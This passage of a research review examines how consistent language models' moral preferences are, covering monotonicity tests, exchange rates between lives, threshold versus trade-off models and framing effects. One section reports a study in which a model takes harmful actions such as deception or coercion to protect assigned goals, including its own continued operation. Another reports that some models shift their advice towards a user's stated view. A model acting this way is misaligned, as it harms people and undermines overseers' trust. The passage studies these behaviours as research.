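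A curve passes the monotonicity test if the win rate never falls from one step to the next. The paper gives these two examples:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First curve | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.90 | Pass |
| Second curve | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.90 | Fail |

The second curve rises at five of its six moves but fails because it drops from 0.50 to 0.48 at the other. A flat curve passes because it never falls.

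### Right within the ladder, less consistent outside it

When models compared two steps of the same ladder, they chose the better one about 97% of the time, but only 59.5% of their curves against the fixed statements were monotone. Similarly, in the previous section, models responded far more to the size of a sum of money when they saw the amounts together. The difference between two steps is obvious when they appear side by side, but a model comparing one step with an alligator's life has to judge the value of that step without seeing the others.

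The table gives the share of monotone curves for the six models that the researchers tested both ways.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |

Reasoning made five of the six models more consistent, most of all GPT-5.4 Nano, but it made GLM-4.5 Hybrid less consistent. Consistency didn't rise steadily with size, since the middle-sized Mini was the most consistent in the GPT-5.4 family, with or without reasoning. This doesn't fit the earlier finding that coherence grows with capability, but three models from one company are weak evidence against a trend across 23. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger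 one, might itself make the small model more consistent.

GLM-4.5 Base, which has had no training as an assistant, had the lowest score in the study, at 10.1%. Its score isn't comparable with the others because the researchers read its probabilities directly instead of counting answers. These probabilities are almost never identical at two neighbouring steps, so a drop of even a thousandth makes the curve fail. A model that gives the same answer at both steps is tied, and a tie passes. Without GLM-4.5 Base, the average rises to 62.8%.

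The highest score is misleading for a different reason. Opus 4.6 ranked the steps within a ladder correctly 98% of the time, but its average curve against the fixed statements was nearly flat. Ajayi and colleagues treat this mismatch as incoherence, but someone can think that intense happiness is better than mild happiness and still care more about an alligator's life than about ten minutes of either. With reasoning on, 80.1% of Opus 4.6's curves were monotone but only 58.0% showed a statistically reliable rise, so at least 22% passed the monotonicity test without one. A scope-insensitive model would do well on that test, as would a model facing outcomes that are very far apart in value.

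Flatter curves may also explain part of the gain from reasoning. In all three GPT-5.4 models, reasoning reduced the share of curves with a reliable rise, for example from 86% to 77% in Nano.

### From drops to cycles

A curve can fail the test without containing a cycle. If the win rate falls from 0.90 at one step to 0.80 at a higher one, the model still prefers both steps to the comparison statement. In a cycle, the model would usually choose the lower step over the statement but the statement over the higher step. The paper doesn't report how many of the failed curves meet that condition. In the slides' example, GLM-4.5 Hybrid chose human happiness over saving the alligator less often at step 4 than at step 3, and less often at step 7 than at step 6. The wording may have contributed to the drop at step 4, which is the short original sentence, while the steps around it are long and detailed.

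The test is also easy to fail, because a curve has six chances to fall. If the moves were independent, a fall probability of about 8% at each one would be enough to bring the pass rate down to 59.5%. Ajayi and colleagues anticipated the complaint that their test is too strict and report two more lenient measures.

Isotonic regression finds the curve closest to the data that never changes direction. The score is the share of the variation in the win rates that this curve explains, and it averaged 0.932. The failing curve in the table above would score over 0.999, because the fit only has to change 0.50 and 0.48 to 0.49. The measure is lenient, since steadily falling curves also score highly and seven random values would score roughly 0.3 to 0.5 on average.

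Held-out prediction is more convincing. For each ladder, the researchers fitted a formula to 80% of the combinations of a step and a comparison statement:

log-odds of choosing the ladder outcome = α + β(t − 4) + γ

Here t is the step, β is the effect of moving up one step, and γ is a separate adjustment for each comparison statement. The researchers then applied the formula to the remaining 20%. Given one answer that favoured the ladder outcome and one that didn't, the formula assigned the higher probability to the one that did about 92% of the time, compared with 66% with the step numbers shuffled. The steps reliably improved prediction in 95% of cases.

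Models therefore usually become more likely to choose an option when it improves, with local reversals. This is compatible with the accuracy that Mazeika and colleagues reported, because a utility function can predict about nine in ten choices even if there is one reversal in seven steps.

### Noise and order at temperature 0

Chance alone could produce a score like 59.5%. If a perfectly consistent model had the first curve in the table as its true probabilities and gave twenty independent answers at each step, its observed curve would be monotone, and so pass, only about 40% of the time.

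But Ajayi and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which makes a model give its most probable answer each time. Hosted models can still vary at that setting, but ten identical prompts will mostly get ten identical answers. The twenty answers are therefore little more than two observations, one for each order, and most win rates should be 0, 0.5 or 1. Random variation between answers is unlikely to explain most of the drops.

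A constant order effect can't explain the drops in win rate either. Suppose a model favours whichever outcome comes first. A poor step loses in both orders, a better one wins only when it is listed first, and a still better one wins in both. The win rate therefore rises from 0 to 0.5 to 1. The order effect would have to change from one step to the next to cause a drop.

Small effects of wording are a more serious rival explanation. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that an indifferent model with no bias towards the first option should give each label half of the probability. At temperature 0, a nearly indifferent model looks certain. If it chooses step 4 over the alligator with a probability of 51% and step 5 over the alligator with a probability of 49%, in both orders, the recorded win rate falls from 1 to 0. This would look like a complete reversal,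 although a small difference in wording could easily shift the probability by two percentage points. Ajayi and colleagues stress that the models answered decisively, with win rates near 0 or 1, but temperature 0 makes almost any model look decisive. The underlying probabilities would show how many of the reversals are near-ties.

### Life and death

Consistency varied widely between the twelve categories of outcome. It was highest for life and species, where an average of 68% of curves were monotone without reasoning and 89% with it. In that category, Opus 4.6 went from 93% to 100% with reasoning, and GPT-5.4 from 56% to 90%. Consistency was lowest for personal freedom, which averaged 38% without reasoning and 39% with it, and religion, which averaged 40% and 43%.

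Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training text, which are deeper about religion than about saving lives. Incommensurable values would fit the same pattern. The researchers also argue that noise would have spread the failures evenly across categories, but this doesn't follow, because the same amount of noise causes more reversals where neighbouring steps are closer in value.

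These category scores are based on very few ladders. Only four of the 100 concern life and species, three concern personal freedom and one concerns religion, compared with 29 about American politics and 15 about personal finances. The overall figure of 59.5% therefore depends more on choices about politics and money than on choices about lives. The high score for life and species could also be partly due to flat curves, if the models chose those outcomes over most of the comparison statements at every step.

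The ladders also leave out variation in quantity, which is the kind a stakes-scaling experiment uses. The researchers removed 92 outcomes that could vary only in quantity, and they told Opus 4.6 to change the quality or magnitude of an outcome rather than the number of items. An outcome could change from a poor generator to an excellent one, but not from one generator to five. A model that is inconsistent about whether intense happiness is worth more than an alligator's life may still consistently prefer a hundred rescues to ten. Researchers could check this by running the same test on ladders built from numbers of lives.

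### Rankings of moral wrongs

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) looked directly for cycles among moral choices. They had five models pick the morally worse of two acts, each of which violated one of seven principles, such as physical care, fairness or loyalty. The acts came in six sets of decreasing severity, each with 21 pairs, and the researchers presented every pair in both orders. They read the probability of each answer from the model instead of sampling repeatedly.

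In 36 of the 60 cases (five models, six sets and two orders), the model's favoured answers fitted a single ranking. Coin flips would produce a single ranking in about one in 400 cases, so the models were far from random. But the model gave every favoured answer a probability of at least 0.9 in only eight of those 36 cases. Reversing the order within each pair changed the ranking, or the cycles that prevented one, for 26 of the 30 combinations of model and set. In one set, the reversal moved physical harm from the worst wrong to the second least bad in Grok's ranking.

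Averaging hid most of this inconsistency. When Wasson and colleagues pooled each model's answers across sets and orders, four of the five models appeared to have a tidy ranking, with physical harm the worst and disloyalty the least bad. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the pooled ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets. Mazeika and colleagues also averaged over the two orders, so their utilities may be more orderly than a model's answers to questions asked in only one order. However, Wasson and colleagues ran all five models without reasoning, and in the ladder study reasoning usually made choices more consistent.

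A model might also have several rankings and switch between them. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven models on four tasks and found that a mixture of rankings often explained inconsistent choices better than a single utility function. In the study of moral wrongs, only 13 of the 60 cases satisfied an exact test for such a mixture. These results are compatible because a mixture can predict choices better than one ranking without fitting them exactly.

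*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) varied the stakes in finer steps, but the stakes concerned the model itself. In one version of its game, choosing 3 scored the most points but also brought a penalty, such as shutdown or deletion, with an intensity from 0 to 10. In another version, giving up a point earned the model free time. The researchers collected 50 answers at each level. They classed only 5 of 48 combinations of model and stake as coherent, and found unstable transitions in 22. In 26 combinations the model made no detectable trade-off, but this is not necessarily incoherent, because a model with no aversion to shutdown should take the points at every intensity.

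### Prices that do not add up

Inconsistency also appears where nothing moral is at stake. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), mostly at Cornell University, asked six models what a person with stated preferences would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They asked for the most the person would pay for an item, and also how far the price of one offer would have to change for the person to be indifferent between it and another.

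Suppose a model estimates that someone would pay at most $300 for one flight and $450 for another. If the flights cost $250 and $350, the person gains $50 from the first and $100 from the second, so the price of the second could rise by $50 before the two were equally attractive. If the model gives $20 when asked directly how much that price could rise, its answer is $30 lower than the figure implied by its earlier estimates.

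The researchers made 48 such comparisons for each model, with 15 answers to every question. Depending on the model, the two methods disagreed by more than chance would explain in 42% to 88% of the comparisons, but the disagreement was large enough to reverse which offer the person should prefer in only 2% to 12.5%. Even the best-fitting set of values left average errors of about 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, and 19% to 45% for hotels. The hotel questions included some odd offers, such as a half-star room at $1,000 a night.

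Ford and colleagues also split a change in flight time or floor area into smaller and smaller steps and added up the model's answers for the steps. With GPT-OSS 120B, the gap between this sum and its answer for the whole change grew from 8% of the price with two steps to 36% with sixteen.

These models were estimating someone else's preferences, and people's own stated prices depend on how researchers ask. The test is also stricter than the one for ladders, because the amounts have to agree as well as the order. Exchange rates between lives also depend on amounts, so if the pattern holds for lives, a model could reliably prefer saving more people while the rates researchers calculate from its answers change with how they ask.

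## Can the data tell a threshold from a fixed cost of breaking a rule?

Suppose a model's choices are consistent, and it refuses to kill one person to save five but would kill one to save a thousand. It may be following a rule with a threshold, or it may be weighing harms against benefits in every case and adding a large penalty for breaking the rule. These explanations can lead to different predictions about untested cases, such as killing ten people instead of one or taking a small risk of killing someone.

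### An agent that charges for killing

Let u(N) be the value that an agent places on N lives, and let k be the fixed cost it charges for breaking the rule. Killing one person to save N then costs it u(1), for the life lost, plus k. The agent kills when

u(N) > u(1) + k

If every life counts equally, u(N) = N. With k = 100, the agent kills only when N is above 101. A threshold deontologist who drops the rule when more than 101 lives are at stake would make the same choices. If both agents answer without error, varying N alone cannot distinguish them.

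The switch point alone doesn't determine the size of the cost, k, either. On a logarithmic curve with a slope of 1, u(N) = ln(N), and the agent kills once N is above e^k, so a cost of only 4.6 puts the switch point at about 100 lives. To work out k, a researcher would have to measure u separately, for instance from rescues in which nobody has to be killed.

The cost can also depend on the act. In *CORDA*, all ten models pulled the lever, but most let five patients die rather than kill a healthy one. An agent that counted lives equally would make the same choices if its fixed cost were less than four lives for pulling the lever and more than four for killing the healthy patient.

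Real models do give stray answers, and these carry information. A noisy trade-off makes killing more likely as the benefit approaches the cost:

log-odds of killing = (u(N) − u(1) − k) / s

Here s is the amount of noise. The table shows invented log-odds for two agents with u(N) = N and k = 100, and for a threshold deontologist who gives a stray answer 2% of the time.

| Agent | N = 11 | N = 51 | N = 91 | N = 111 | N = 151 |
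|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade-off, s = 10 | −9 | −5 | −1 | 1 | 5 |
| Trade-off, s = 1 | −90 | −50 | −10 | 10 | 50 |
| Threshold | −3.9 | −3.9 | −3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

### Where the predictions differ

Below the switch point, each extra life should raise the log-odds of killing if the model is making a trade-off, but have no effect if it is applying a simple threshold. Researchers who only count answers could easily miss this difference, because log-odds of −9 and −5 correspond to probabilities of about 0.0001 and 0.007, and a hundred answers at each value might well include no choice to kill. To detect it, they would need the model's internal probabilities.

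Not every threshold deontologist predicts flat log-odds, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes Joseph Raz's idea that a norm takes away the usual force of competing reasons. An agent with such a norm would ignore extra lives below the threshold. But an agent that isn't sure where its threshold lies would become more willing to kill as N grew, because a larger N is more likely to be past it. Flat log-odds would be more informative than rising ones, provided the same model responds to numbers when no rule is involved.

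A threshold should also produce an abrupt switch, but so does a trade-off with little noise, as the middle row of the table shows. Rescues without any killing could again provide a baseline. If it takes ten more lives to raise a model's log-odds by 1 in a rescue, the slope around the switch point should be roughly the same under a trade-off, and a much steeper climb would favor a threshold. A gentle climb wouldn't rule out a threshold, since a threshold can be vague. The curve also doesn't have to jump all the way to a probability of 1. Alexander says that killing becomes permissible or mandatory past the threshold, and an agent that thinks it merely permissible might still refuse some of the time.

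A better test is to increase the number of people killed. The table gives the minimum number of people each agent would need to save to be willing to kill 1, 10 or 100, if every life counts equally.

| Agent | Kills 1 | Kills 10 | Kills 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost of 100 per act | 102 | 111 | 201 |
| Cost of 100 per victim | 102 | 1,011 | 10,101 |
| Simple threshold of 101 lives | 102 | 102 | 102 |
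| Sliding threshold of 101 lives per victim | 102 | 1,011 | 10,101 |

The simple threshold deontologist makes distinctive choices. Once more than 101 lives are at stake, this agent considers only the total, so it would kill 100 people to save 102. But an agent with a sliding threshold, which rises with the seriousness of the wrong, can make exactly the same choices as one that applies a per-victim cost.

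*Trolley Problems Reimagined*, by Nelkin, McKenzie and colleagues, describes experiments of this kind on people. Most participants were confident that someone should not kill 99 people to save 100. They were about evenly split on killing one to save two, and most confidently favored killing one to save 100. Their average answers were nearly identical for killing 1 to save 2, 10 to save 20 and 100 to save 200. The answers therefore depended on the ratio of people saved to people killed rather than the difference, which rules out a fixed cost per act if lives count equally. It doesn't rule out a cost per victim. It also doesn't rule out a fixed cost per act if the value of lives grows with the logarithm of their number, because ln(200) − ln(100) equals ln(2) − ln(1).

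Nelkin and colleagues nevertheless read their results as support for threshold deontology. They considered a rival theory that treats a killing as worse than a natural death, whoever commits it. The people in danger in their scenarios would themselves be killed, so under this theory one killing would always be better than two, but participants didn't always favor it. This argument doesn't rule out the kind of agent considered here, which treats only the killings it commits itself as worse than other deaths.

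Offering more than two options can also help distinguish a threshold from a fixed cost. In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) gave 1,745 people a wartime dilemma in which sacrificing more civilians would save more soldiers. With only the two extreme options, a person who follows a threshold and one who weighs the two groups in fixed proportions would both switch at a single ratio. But most versions of the dilemma also let people sacrifice some of the civilians, and 71% of participants chose such a compromise at least once. Around 60% of those who compromised had no violations on a strict test of consistency, whereas random answers typically produced 61.

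A rule that forbids killing any civilians until a threshold, and then stops applying entirely, would not lead to compromises. Weighing soldiers' lives against civilians' lives would lead to them if each extra life saved in a group adds a little less value than the one before. A threshold deontologist could still compromise, though, because the Stanford Encyclopedia entry notes that it is unclear how one should reason past the threshold. If the rule applied again as soon as few enough soldiers were in danger, the agent would stop partway. The psychology behind the compromises is also in dispute. Joshua Greene replied that his theory, in which emotion competes with reasoning, allows for them. Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023), in *Reply to Greene*, answered that it can't explain why the compromises were so consistent.

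Another way to tell the views apart is to vary the risk of breaking the rule. Pruss (2022) points out that if breaking a rule is worse than a million deaths, a 1% risk of breaking it is worse than ten thousand deaths. An agent that weighed rule-breaking this way would let thousands of people die to avoid that small risk, which Pruss finds very implausible even for a person of principle. For the agent with k = 100, certain killing is as bad as 101 deaths, so a 10% risk of killing is as bad as 10.1 deaths and a 1% risk is about as bad as one. It should accept the 10% risk to save 11 people and the 1% risk to save two. A threshold deontologist might instead ignore small risks, or treat any risk of killing as a violation and keep the same switch point.

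In one of Nelkin and colleagues' experiments, a small chance of killing many people had the same effect as certainly killing one, as long as the expected numbers of deaths and rescues were the same. A trade-off predicts this, but so does a threshold that depends on the expected ratio.

Finally, a model might treat a lie and a threat differently even when they are equally severe. A deontologist may do this because of a strict rule against only one of them, while an agent with a single scale of harm should treat them alike. But neither result would be decisive, because an agent without strict rules can give each kind of wrong a different penalty, and a sliding threshold can depend on severity alone.

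The sliding version is hard to rule out because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, it can perhaps be shown to recommend exactly the same acts as a consequentialism that gives extra weight to what the agent itself does. If so, we could not distinguish the two from verdicts alone. We would need evidence of how the agent reaches its verdicts, including how its log-odds change along the way.

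### Goals against harms

*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) measured log-odds for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an older open model from Alibaba, across many combinations of benefit and harm. In each conflict, the model could preserve its goal only by taking a harmful action.

The 14 goals ranged from sparing a user a ten-minute wait to preventing a hundred deaths. Twelve covered the model's own continued operation, an organization's objectives, the welfare of one person and the welfare of many, each at three levels of importance. The other two came from earlier safety tests. The 18 harms covered six categories, including deception, coercion and withholding help, at three levels of severity. Pairing every goal with every harm gave 252 conflicts. Jaipersaud and Creager asked about each conflict in ten versions,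 using five wordings, each with the options in both orders, and averaged the log-odds of the harmful option.

The researchers estimated the importance of goals and the severity of harms separately. For every pair of goals, they asked the language model which loss would be worse, and for every pair of harms, which action would be worse. They then used a Bradley–Terry model to give each goal an importance score G and each harm a severity score H. A single scale worked well for each set, with the scores matching the language model's preferred answer for 99% of the pairs of goals and 98% of the pairs of harms. None of these questions compared a goal with a harm, so the scores contained no direct information about conflicts between the two.

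The main formula simply adds the two scores:

log-odds of the harmful option = α + β_G × G − β_H × H

Jaipersaud and Creager fitted the formula to some of the conflicts and tested it on the rest. The table compares it with simpler and more complicated formulas.

| Formula | Held-out variation explained |
|---|---|
| Goal importance only | 23% |
| Harm severity only | 30% |
| Importance and severity, added | 56% |
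| The same, plus harm categories | 59% |
| The same, plus an interaction term | 59% |
| A separate effect for each goal and each harm, added | 81% |
| Separate effects plus a flexible interaction | 89% |

With only three adjustable numbers, the additive formula explained more than half of the variation. It did almost as well on goals and harms that were left out of the conflicts used to fit it (54% and 56%).

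### What additivity can and cannot show

In a trade-off, a more important goal raises the log-odds by the same amount however great the harm. With a threshold, the effect depends on the harm, because a more important goal makes no difference unless it takes the agent past the threshold. These invented log-odds show the contrast.

| Agent and harm | Minor goal | Major goal | Effect of the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
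| Trade-off, mild harm | −1 | 3 | 4 |
| Trade-off, severe harm | −5 | −1 | 4 |
| Threshold, mild harm | −4 | 4 | 8 |
| Threshold, severe harm | −4 | −4 | 0 |

Qwen's answers looked more like the trade-off, because adding an interaction term, which lets the effect of the goal vary with the severity of the harm, barely improved the predictions. The answers also count against two versions of deontology. They don't fit an absolute rule against these harms, because the importance of the goal affected them, or a simple threshold that is the same for every harm, because severity affected them too.

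A sliding threshold is much harder to rule out. Suppose an agent switches abruptly from almost always refusing (log-odds of −5) to almost always acting (log-odds of 5) once the goal is more important than the harm is severe. If importance and severity are spread evenly over the same range, the additive formula still explains about two thirds of the variation in this agent's log-odds, and adding an interaction term (importance times severity) explains no more. The 56% and the weak interaction are therefore no evidence against this kind of threshold. The 81% is better evidence for a trade-off, because separate effects for each goal and harm would still explain only two thirds of this agent's variation.

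Averaging over ten versions of each conflict may also have hidden sharp switches, just as pooling several drivers' choices can hide them. Log-odds can also change steadily while the choices hardly change. When Jaipersaud and Creager had the model act on its answers, it took the harmful action nearly every time in 135 of the conflicts and almost never in 62. Someone who saw only these actions could reasonably say that most of them followed a rule.

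The gap between 56% and 81% means that particular goals and harms affected the choice in ways that their importance and severity scores don't capture. Some of these effects could come from ordinary errors in the scores, but others could come from rules against particular acts, which the model refuses more often than their severity would predict. Jaipersaud and Creager take the small gain from harm categories as evidence against rules that protect a whole category. But they measured severity partly by asking which action would be "worse to perform". A model with a strict rule against deception would probably call deceptive acts worse, so the severity scores may already include the effect of the rule.

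These results come from one model, and newer models tend to follow moral rules more strictly. The experiment also never varied the number of lives a harmful act would save while holding everything else fixed, so it can't show what happens just below a switch point.

### From the choice to the action

Jaipersaud and Creager also tested whether the model acted on its choices. After it picked an option, they told it to carry out one of two actions in a fictional sandbox and said it was free to reconsider. In some runs they inserted the answer themselves, to see what followed a choice the model would rarely make. The model took the harmful action about 98% of the time after the harmful answer and about 3% of the time after a refusal, so the probability of the harmful answer was almost the same as the probability of the harmful action. This close match was easy to achieve, because the two actions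 repeated the two options and the prompt showed which one the model had supposedly chosen.

The researchers then wrote short fictional scenarios around 94 of the conflicts. The added context made refusal much more likely:

log-odds with context = −7.53 + 1.10 × log-odds without context

Because 1.10 is close to 1, context lowered the log-odds by a roughly constant amount, much as a higher fixed cost would. In a conflict where the model would choose the harmful option 99% of the time, the log-odds would drop from 5 to about −2, or 12%. The order of the conflicts changed somewhat, with a rank correlation of 0.69. If a model's log-odds rose by 1 every time the number of lives saved grew 2.7-fold, a drop of 7.5 would move its switch point to nearly 1,900 times as many lives.

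The rate of harmful choices also varied with the form of the answer. In the same scenarios, the model gave the harmful option an average probability of 38% when choosing between two letters. It took the harmful action in 48% of responses when it described its next step in a sentence, and in 74% when it had to issue a command to a software tool.

In a longer version, the model worked through a simulated mailbox over several turns. It took the harmful action in 45% of runs when the prompt named that action as the only way to preserve the goal, and in 25% when the model had to work this out from messages that were already open. When it also had to find and open the messages itself, the rate fell to 2.8%, but in 84% of these runs it neither took the harmful action nor refused it. In the runs where it did one or the other, it took the harmful action about 18% of the time, so the 2.8% rate is weak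 evidence of a nearly absolute rule.

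## Do the choices reveal values or reflect how the question is put?

On the same dilemmas, Qwen made harmful choices nearly twice as often when it had to issue a command as when it picked a letter. If the form of a question matters that much, an exchange rate or a switch point may reflect the questionnaire more than the model. We normally expect a value to stay the same when the wording changes but the stakes don't, and to have some effect on behaviour. Critics have tested fitted utilities for both properties.

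### Letting the model say it has no preference

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) returned to the eleven countries for which Mazeika and colleagues had published GPT-4o's exchange rates. For every pair of countries, they asked GPT-4o to rate its preference between saving one person from each. They asked about each pair in both directions and repeated everything three times. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, GPT-4o chose that answer for every pair. After they removed the middle answer, GPT-4o again ranked some countries above others.

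Khan and colleagues conclude that the national ranking comes largely from the forced choice. Mazeika and colleagues defend forced choices as a standard method in behavioural economics, and argue that indifference doesn't distort the results. A model with no preference will pick each country about half the time across both orders, so the two will get equal utilities. Removing the neutral option therefore can't create a consistent ranking by itself. GPT-4o must have leaned towards some countries already, and "No preference" hid this. A model could also have learned that "No preference" is the proper reply to a question about nationality, without this affecting its other choices.

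Both sides could be right if the bias is small. As noted earlier, a rate of ten to one could come from a strong national bias (with a slope of 1) or from a mild one in a model that barely responds to numbers (a slope of 0.2). A model with a mild bias could easily choose a neutral option every time, which would be odd for a model with a strong one. GPT-4o's neutral answers therefore fit a mild bias better.

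However, Khan and colleagues always compared one life with one life, and they averaged ratings instead of calculating exchange rates. A better test would ask a model to save either one person from Japan or two from the United States, with a neutral option. A model that uses nationality only to break ties would save the two Americans. A model that values one Japanese life as much as ten American lives, with a slope of 1, would save the Japanese person in about 95% of forced choices and should rarely choose the neutral option.

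### Whether neutral answers hide anything

*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, lets us check whether the preferences hidden by neutral answers predict anything. It tested 24 models on 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. It measured stated preferences by asking which of two values mattered more in general. It measured revealed preferences with 3,000 dilemmas in which each action served different values, ranking the values by how often the model chose the actions that served them. In some conditions the model could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends".

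When the researchers allowed these neutral answers to the general questions, models gave them between 48.2% and 100% of the time. They dropped the neutral answers, ranked the values from the remaining answers, and calculated the correlation between each model's stated and revealed rankings.

| General questions | Dilemmas | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
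| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Higher for most models; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

The change from the first row to the second is evidence against the defence of forced choices. If a model's forced answers to the general questions reflected real leanings, including them should have improved the match with its choices in the dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, including them made the match much worse, so many of those answers were probably close to random.

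The third row is harder to interpret. Mahajan and colleagues take the drop as a sign that many models have no firm ranking of values in concrete situations. But when a model gives mostly neutral answers, the ranking rests on the few decisive ones, so it would be unreliable even if the model had firm values. The second row also gives some support to forced choices, because Llama's forced answers to the dilemmas matched a ranking it had given elsewhere without being forced to. Forcing a choice seems to produce some information when the question is concrete but noise when it is abstract. Questions about rescuing a given number of people fall somewhere between.

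"Equal Preference" and "Depends" also mean different things, and an experiment that varies the stakes could distinguish them. A model that values two lives equally should stop giving a neutral answer once one side has an extra life. If it still answers "Depends" when the choice is between one life and fifty, it is declining to compare the two sides, so an exchange rate can't describe its answers.

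### Spelling out who dies

In the original wording, an exchange-rate question might offer a choice between 600 Christians being saved from terminal illness and 500 Muslims being saved, without specifying what happens to the other group. One critic reran the experiment on GPT-4o with the published code, then reworded each option to state both who was saved and who died. The first option became that 600 Christians are saved and 500 Muslims die.

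| Exchange rate for GPT-4o | Original wording | Deaths spelled out |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese lives equal to one Nigerian life | 1.87 | 1.21 |
| American lives equal to one Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Christian lives equal to one atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |

The order of the three countries stayed the same, but the gap between Japan and the United States shrank from 6.2 to 1.7. This was an informal rerun, and even with the original wording it gave 6.2 instead of the published figure of about ten. Some of the variation therefore comes from the estimates themselves, but the drop is still large.

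The critic argues that GPT-4o treated the original options as two pieces of news. News that someone in Nigeria has recovered from malaria is good, but the same news about someone in the United States is more worrying, because malaria is rare there and the case might be part of an outbreak. Someone who valued both lives equally could therefore prefer the news from Nigeria. Mazeika and colleagues reply that their question was about terminal illness, which is common everywhere, so learning that some Americans are terminally ill reveals nothing new. They also added that the people "would otherwise die" and report that this hardly changed the size of the utilities.

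That answers the malaria example, but it doesn't explain why the rates fell. Mazeika and colleagues point out that a question describes different states of the world when it spells out the deaths, so the utilities needn't be identical. They also accept that a model has no single utility function, and report that the rates move much closer to 1 when the model reasons before it answers. They compare this to the difference between a person's quick reactions and considered judgements. On this view the rates are real, but each applies only to a particular way of asking. The claim that GPT-4o values a Japanese life at ten American ones would then need to specify how the question was worded and that the model answered without reasoning first.

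The rates could also have fallen without any change in national bias. The new wording mentions both numbers in both options, which may have increased their effect on the model's choices. If the gap between the two countries' curves stayed the same, a slope about three and a half times as steep would lower the rate from 6.2 to 1.7. The same drop would occur if the slope stayed the same and the gap shrank by about 70%. Publishing the slopes for both wordings would show which happened.

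### What an order effect means

Models often favour whichever option comes first, or whichever comes second. Mazeika and colleagues average over both orders. They defend this in an appendix to the updated paper, arguing that a model favours one position when it is indifferent between the options but has to choose, much as a person with no preference might always pick "A".

A simple example supports part of this. Suppose a slight preference for X adds 0.2 to the log-odds of choosing it, being listed first adds 3, and being listed second subtracts 3. The model picks X 96% of the time when it comes first and 6% when it comes second, which averages 51%. Without the order effect, it would pick X 55% of the time. Averaging the two orders therefore makes the preference look weaker than it is, but a steady habit of picking the first option can't produce a false preference for one country.

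But an order effect of this kind doesn't always mean the model is indifferent. If its preference for X adds 2 to the log-odds, it would pick X 88% of the time without the order effect. With the order effect, it picks X 99% of the time when X comes first and only 27% when X comes second. Its usual choice changes with the order despite a clear preference for X, so such a change shows only that the preference is weaker than the order effect.

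The indifference account also predicts that order should stop mattering as one option gets better. A model may pick whichever group comes first when each contains one person, but it should save a hundred people over one in either order. The reversals Wasson and colleagues found are hard to explain as indifference, since in one set the order decided whether Grok ranked physical harm as the worst wrong or nearly the least bad. The critic who reran the exchange rates suggested treating position as having its own utility. If being listed first is worth 0.5 on the utility scale, then by the earlier formula it is equivalent to multiplying the number of lives by 1.6 at a slope of 1, and by 12 at a slope of 0.2.

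### Irrelevant changes in a conversation

Most people who consult a chatbot about a moral problem describe it in a conversation, where order and wording vary naturally. In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, simulated 48,000 such conversations with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro. They used 200 dilemmas, half about everyday life and half about situations an AI agent might face. In each conversation, a simulated user gave one reason for an action and one against it, then asked what to do. A second model scored the advice from −1 (definitely don't) to 1 (definitely do).

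The researchers changed features of the conversation that should not affect the advice, and none of the four models passed every test:

- Reversing the order of the two reasons switched the model's recommendation in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model.
- Giving the reasons in separate messages instead of one switched it in 10% to 24%.
- When the user said at the start what they thought was right, GPT-5.4 Pro and the two Gemini models moved towards that view by 2% to 6.5% of the scale on average. In single cases the advice moved by as much as 75% of the scale. Claude showed no significant shift.

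Irrelevant remarks, such as comments about the weather, did not change the advice of any of the four models. The models usually changed their advice when the user added a relevant fact, although Claude's advice hardly changed when the new fact favoured the action in a dilemma about an AI agent. So the advice does depend on reasons, and its inconsistency is not general randomness.

The order of the reasons significantly affected the average score only when they came in separate messages, in which case the later reason counted for more. Something besides order may contribute to this effect, because a model that has already replied might treat a new reason from the user as an objection and give it extra weight, as a human adviser might. The dilemmas were also ones on which reasonable people disagree, so small influences could easily change the model's answer. Because of cost, the researchers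 ran each conversation only once, so a few of the reversals may be changes that would have occurred anyway, even at the temperature of 0 they used.

These influences should matter less when the dilemma is clearer. Nobody varied the number of lives in these conversations, so we don't know whether a model that changes its answer to a close call would also do so with a thousand lives on one side. The other format tests by Khan and colleagues have the same problem. They asked five models 180 survey questions about social attitudes, with the possible answers listed in ascending or descending order. The order often shifted the models' answers by more than the typical difference between people in different countries. Because the questions were about attitudes, this is weaker evidence about rescues than about opinion surveys.

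### Writing a news article or a Reddit post

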